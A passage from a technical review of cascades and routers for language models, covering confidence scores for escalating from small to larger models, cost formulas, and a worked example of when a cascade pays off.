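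The average AUROC was 0.705 for identifying the topic of a text and 0.612 for reading comprehension, but only 0.510 for questions that tested knowledge and reasoning. When half of the questions were passed on to the larger model, choosing them by margin beat choosing them at random by 2.5 to 5.6 percentage points on topics and by 1.4 to 4.7 on reading. On knowledge and reasoning, only one of the three model families showed a statistically significant gain, of 1.1 points. Choosing by margin missed many errors that could have been corrected, because the small models were often confident when they were wrong. It reached an accuracy of 20% to 25%, compared with 33% to 36% for a perfect selection.

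With a single threshold, the rate of calls to the larger model also differed between languages by up to 30 percentage points. Giving each language the same quota of calls removed this gap and lowered overall accuracy only slightly.

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derives a formula for the accuracy that a score adds over random calls, averaged over all call rates. For two models it is

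$$\text{gain} = \pi_S(1-\pi_S)\left(A_S-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) - \pi_L(1-\pi_L)\left(A_L-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here $\pi_S$ and $\pi_L$ are the accuracies of the small and larger models. $A_S$ is the usual AUROC, which measures how well the small model's score predicts the small model's errors, and $A_L$ measures how well the same score predicts the larger model's errors.

Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time and the larger one 81%. With $A_S$ at 0.77 and $A_L$ at 0.65, the gain is 0.065 − 0.023, or 4.2 percentage points. If $A_L$ is also 0.77, the gain falls to 2.3 points, even though the score detects the small model's hallucinations equally well. Probability scores carry this risk because they tend to identify hard questions, many of which will also be hard for the larger model.

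Questions that both models get wrong are better candidates for a refusal. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) proposes letting the small model decline such questions before the larger one runs. Because the same questions tend to be difficult for both models, the small model can predict when the larger one would also decline.

### Other ways to choose a model

Unlike a cascade, a router chooses a model before any model has answered. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) points out that a router cannot switch to another model afterward. The paper combines the two approaches in a system that can keep switching models until an answer is good enough.

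Routers avoid generating a small-model answer that the system will discard, but most need training. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) describes several kinds, including classifiers that predict whether each model will be right and methods that look up similar past questions. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared routing methods on 21 datasets with 33 models and found that most performed about equally well. Several recent methods, including commercial products, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. Zhao and colleagues chose a cascade partly to avoid training an extra model, and these results suggest they gave up little by doing so.

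*Pro-Router* (2026) found that on a busy server, a cascade can also make the small model a bottleneck while the larger model is underused, because every request goes to the small model first. This matters much less on a phone or laptop with one user.

Many cascades use simpler signals than AttenHScore. *Optimising Calls to Large Language Models with Uncertainty-Based Two-Tier Selection* (Ramírez, Birch and Titov, 2024) uses the token margin. *UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) averages this margin over the answer and uses labelled examples to convert the average into a probability of error. On 37,500 photo-search queries, a cascade of models with 4 and 12 billion parameters reached an F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.932 for the larger model alone, with a reported saving of 31%.

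That saving is too high for a true cascade. For a query that goes to the larger model, Kotte's formula includes only the larger model's cost, although the small model has already answered the query. The published costs imply that about 53% of queries went to the larger model. Adding the small model's cost for those queries reduces the saving to about 13%.

*Confident or Seek Stronger* (Chuang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of small models on this task, covering eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, eight uncertainty measures and 14 datasets. Perplexity and two classifiers trained on internal vectors were consistently the best guides to when to call a larger model, while asking the small model to state its confidence worked poorly. Perplexity's success here is a further reason not to generalise from its failure in the AttenHScore experiment.

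The distribution of confidence scores depended mainly on the model and the measure, and hardly at all on the dataset. A developer can therefore use existing datasets to find the threshold that will produce a chosen call rate on new questions. But if a model's scores are distributed similarly on easy and hard datasets, the same threshold will produce similar call rates on both and let through many more errors on the hard ones.

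Software agents carry out a task through a series of actions, so they can call a larger model for individual steps. Younesi (2026), in *Do I Need the Cloud?*, trained a classifier to predict when the next action of a 1.5-billion-parameter model would fail, using token uncertainty and features of the action. With a 7-billion-parameter model handling 30% of the actions, the agent completed 69 of 100 tasks. It completed 48 without help, 57 when the system chose one model for the whole task, and an average of 60 when the system chose the larger model's steps at random. The lead over random selection could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.6 to 18.8 percentage points.

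### When a cascade pays

If the small model costs $c_S$ per question, the larger one costs $c_L$, and the system calls the larger one for a share $r$ of the questions, Gupta and colleagues give the average cost of a cascade as

$$c_S + r\,c_L$$

This is less than the cost of always using the larger model only if $r$ is below $1 - c_S/c_L$. If the larger model costs ten times as much as the small one, $r$ must be below 90%, and if it costs twice as much, $r$ must be below 50%. AttenHScore's running mean may well produce a rate near 50%, so in the second case it could save nothing.

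Suppose answering 1,000 questions costs $1 with the small model and $10 with the larger one. The small model gets 400 wrong. The larger model would get 60% of those right, along with 95% of the 600 that the small model answers correctly, for a total of 810. The detector flags 70% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones, which gives an AUROC of about 0.77 if its scores for wrong and right answers follow bell curves of the same width.

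The detector flags 280 wrong answers and 180 right ones, so the system makes 460 calls, which cost $4.60. The larger model corrects 168 of the wrong answers and spoils 9 of the right ones:

| System | Right answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 600 | $1.00 |
| Cascade with 460 random calls | 697 | $5.60 |
| Cascade with the detector | 759 | $5.60 |
| Larger model alone | 810 | $10.00 |

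Compared with the small model alone, the cascade removes 159 errors for an extra $4.60, or 2.9 cents each. Using the larger model for everything would remove another 51 errors for another $4.40, or 8.6 cents each. Of these three choices, the small model alone is best when an error costs less than 2.9 cents, the cascade when it costs between 2.9 and 8.6 cents, and the larger model when it costs more.

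With random calls, the cascade is never the best choice, whatever price is put on an error. Each error it removes costs 4.8 cents, while using the larger model for every question would remove the remaining errors for only 3.9 cents each. The cascade is also never the best choice with the working detector if the larger model costs only $2 per 1,000 questions. The cascade would then cost $1.92, 8 cents less than the larger model, but make 51 more errors.

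The small model's error rate also matters. If it gets only 100 of the 1,000 questions wrong and all else stays the same, the detector flags 70 wrong answers and 270 right ones. The cascade corrects 42 errors and introduces about 13, so at the original price of $10 per 1,000 questions, each error removed costs about 12 cents. The cascade would still beat the larger model alone, with about 929 right answers compared with 915, for less than half the cost, because it keeps most of the small model's correct answers, including some to questions that the larger model would get wrong.
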